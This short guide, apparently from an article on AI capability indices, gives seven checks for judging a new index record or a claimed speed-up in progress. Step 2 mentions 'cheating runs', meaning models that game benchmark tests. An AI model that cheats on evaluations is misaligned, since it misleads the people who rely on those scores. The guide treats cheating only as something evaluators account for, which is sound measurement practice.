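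### What to do with a new index result

A reader who sees a new record or a steeper trend can work through these checks in order, starting with the cheapest.

1. Compare the gain with the uncertainty. Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in September was 2 ECI points, while the intervals for leading models extended about 3 points either way, so there was no clear lead to explain.
2. Find out which component scores produced the gain, who ran those tests and under what settings. Look for a record of how cheating runs were counted.
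3. Remove the most surprising score and see how far the index falls. If the gain depends on one test, look for the same strength on other tests of that ability.
4. Look for results on fresh questions, then on tasks in an unfamiliar format. Check that other models found the fresh questions about as hard as the old ones.
5. Look for evidence that isn't part of the index, such as a randomised trial, work that experts have judged or a solution to an open problem. Ask how many failures went unreported.
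6. If the claim is that progress has sped up, try other start dates, other sets of models and a one-off jump. Treat an acceleration that appears in only some versions as a reason to collect more data.
7. Apply the result only to the kinds of work that these checks covered. Strong evidence on checkable software tasks supports a forecast about checkable software tasks, and a forecast about research judgement needs evidence of its own.
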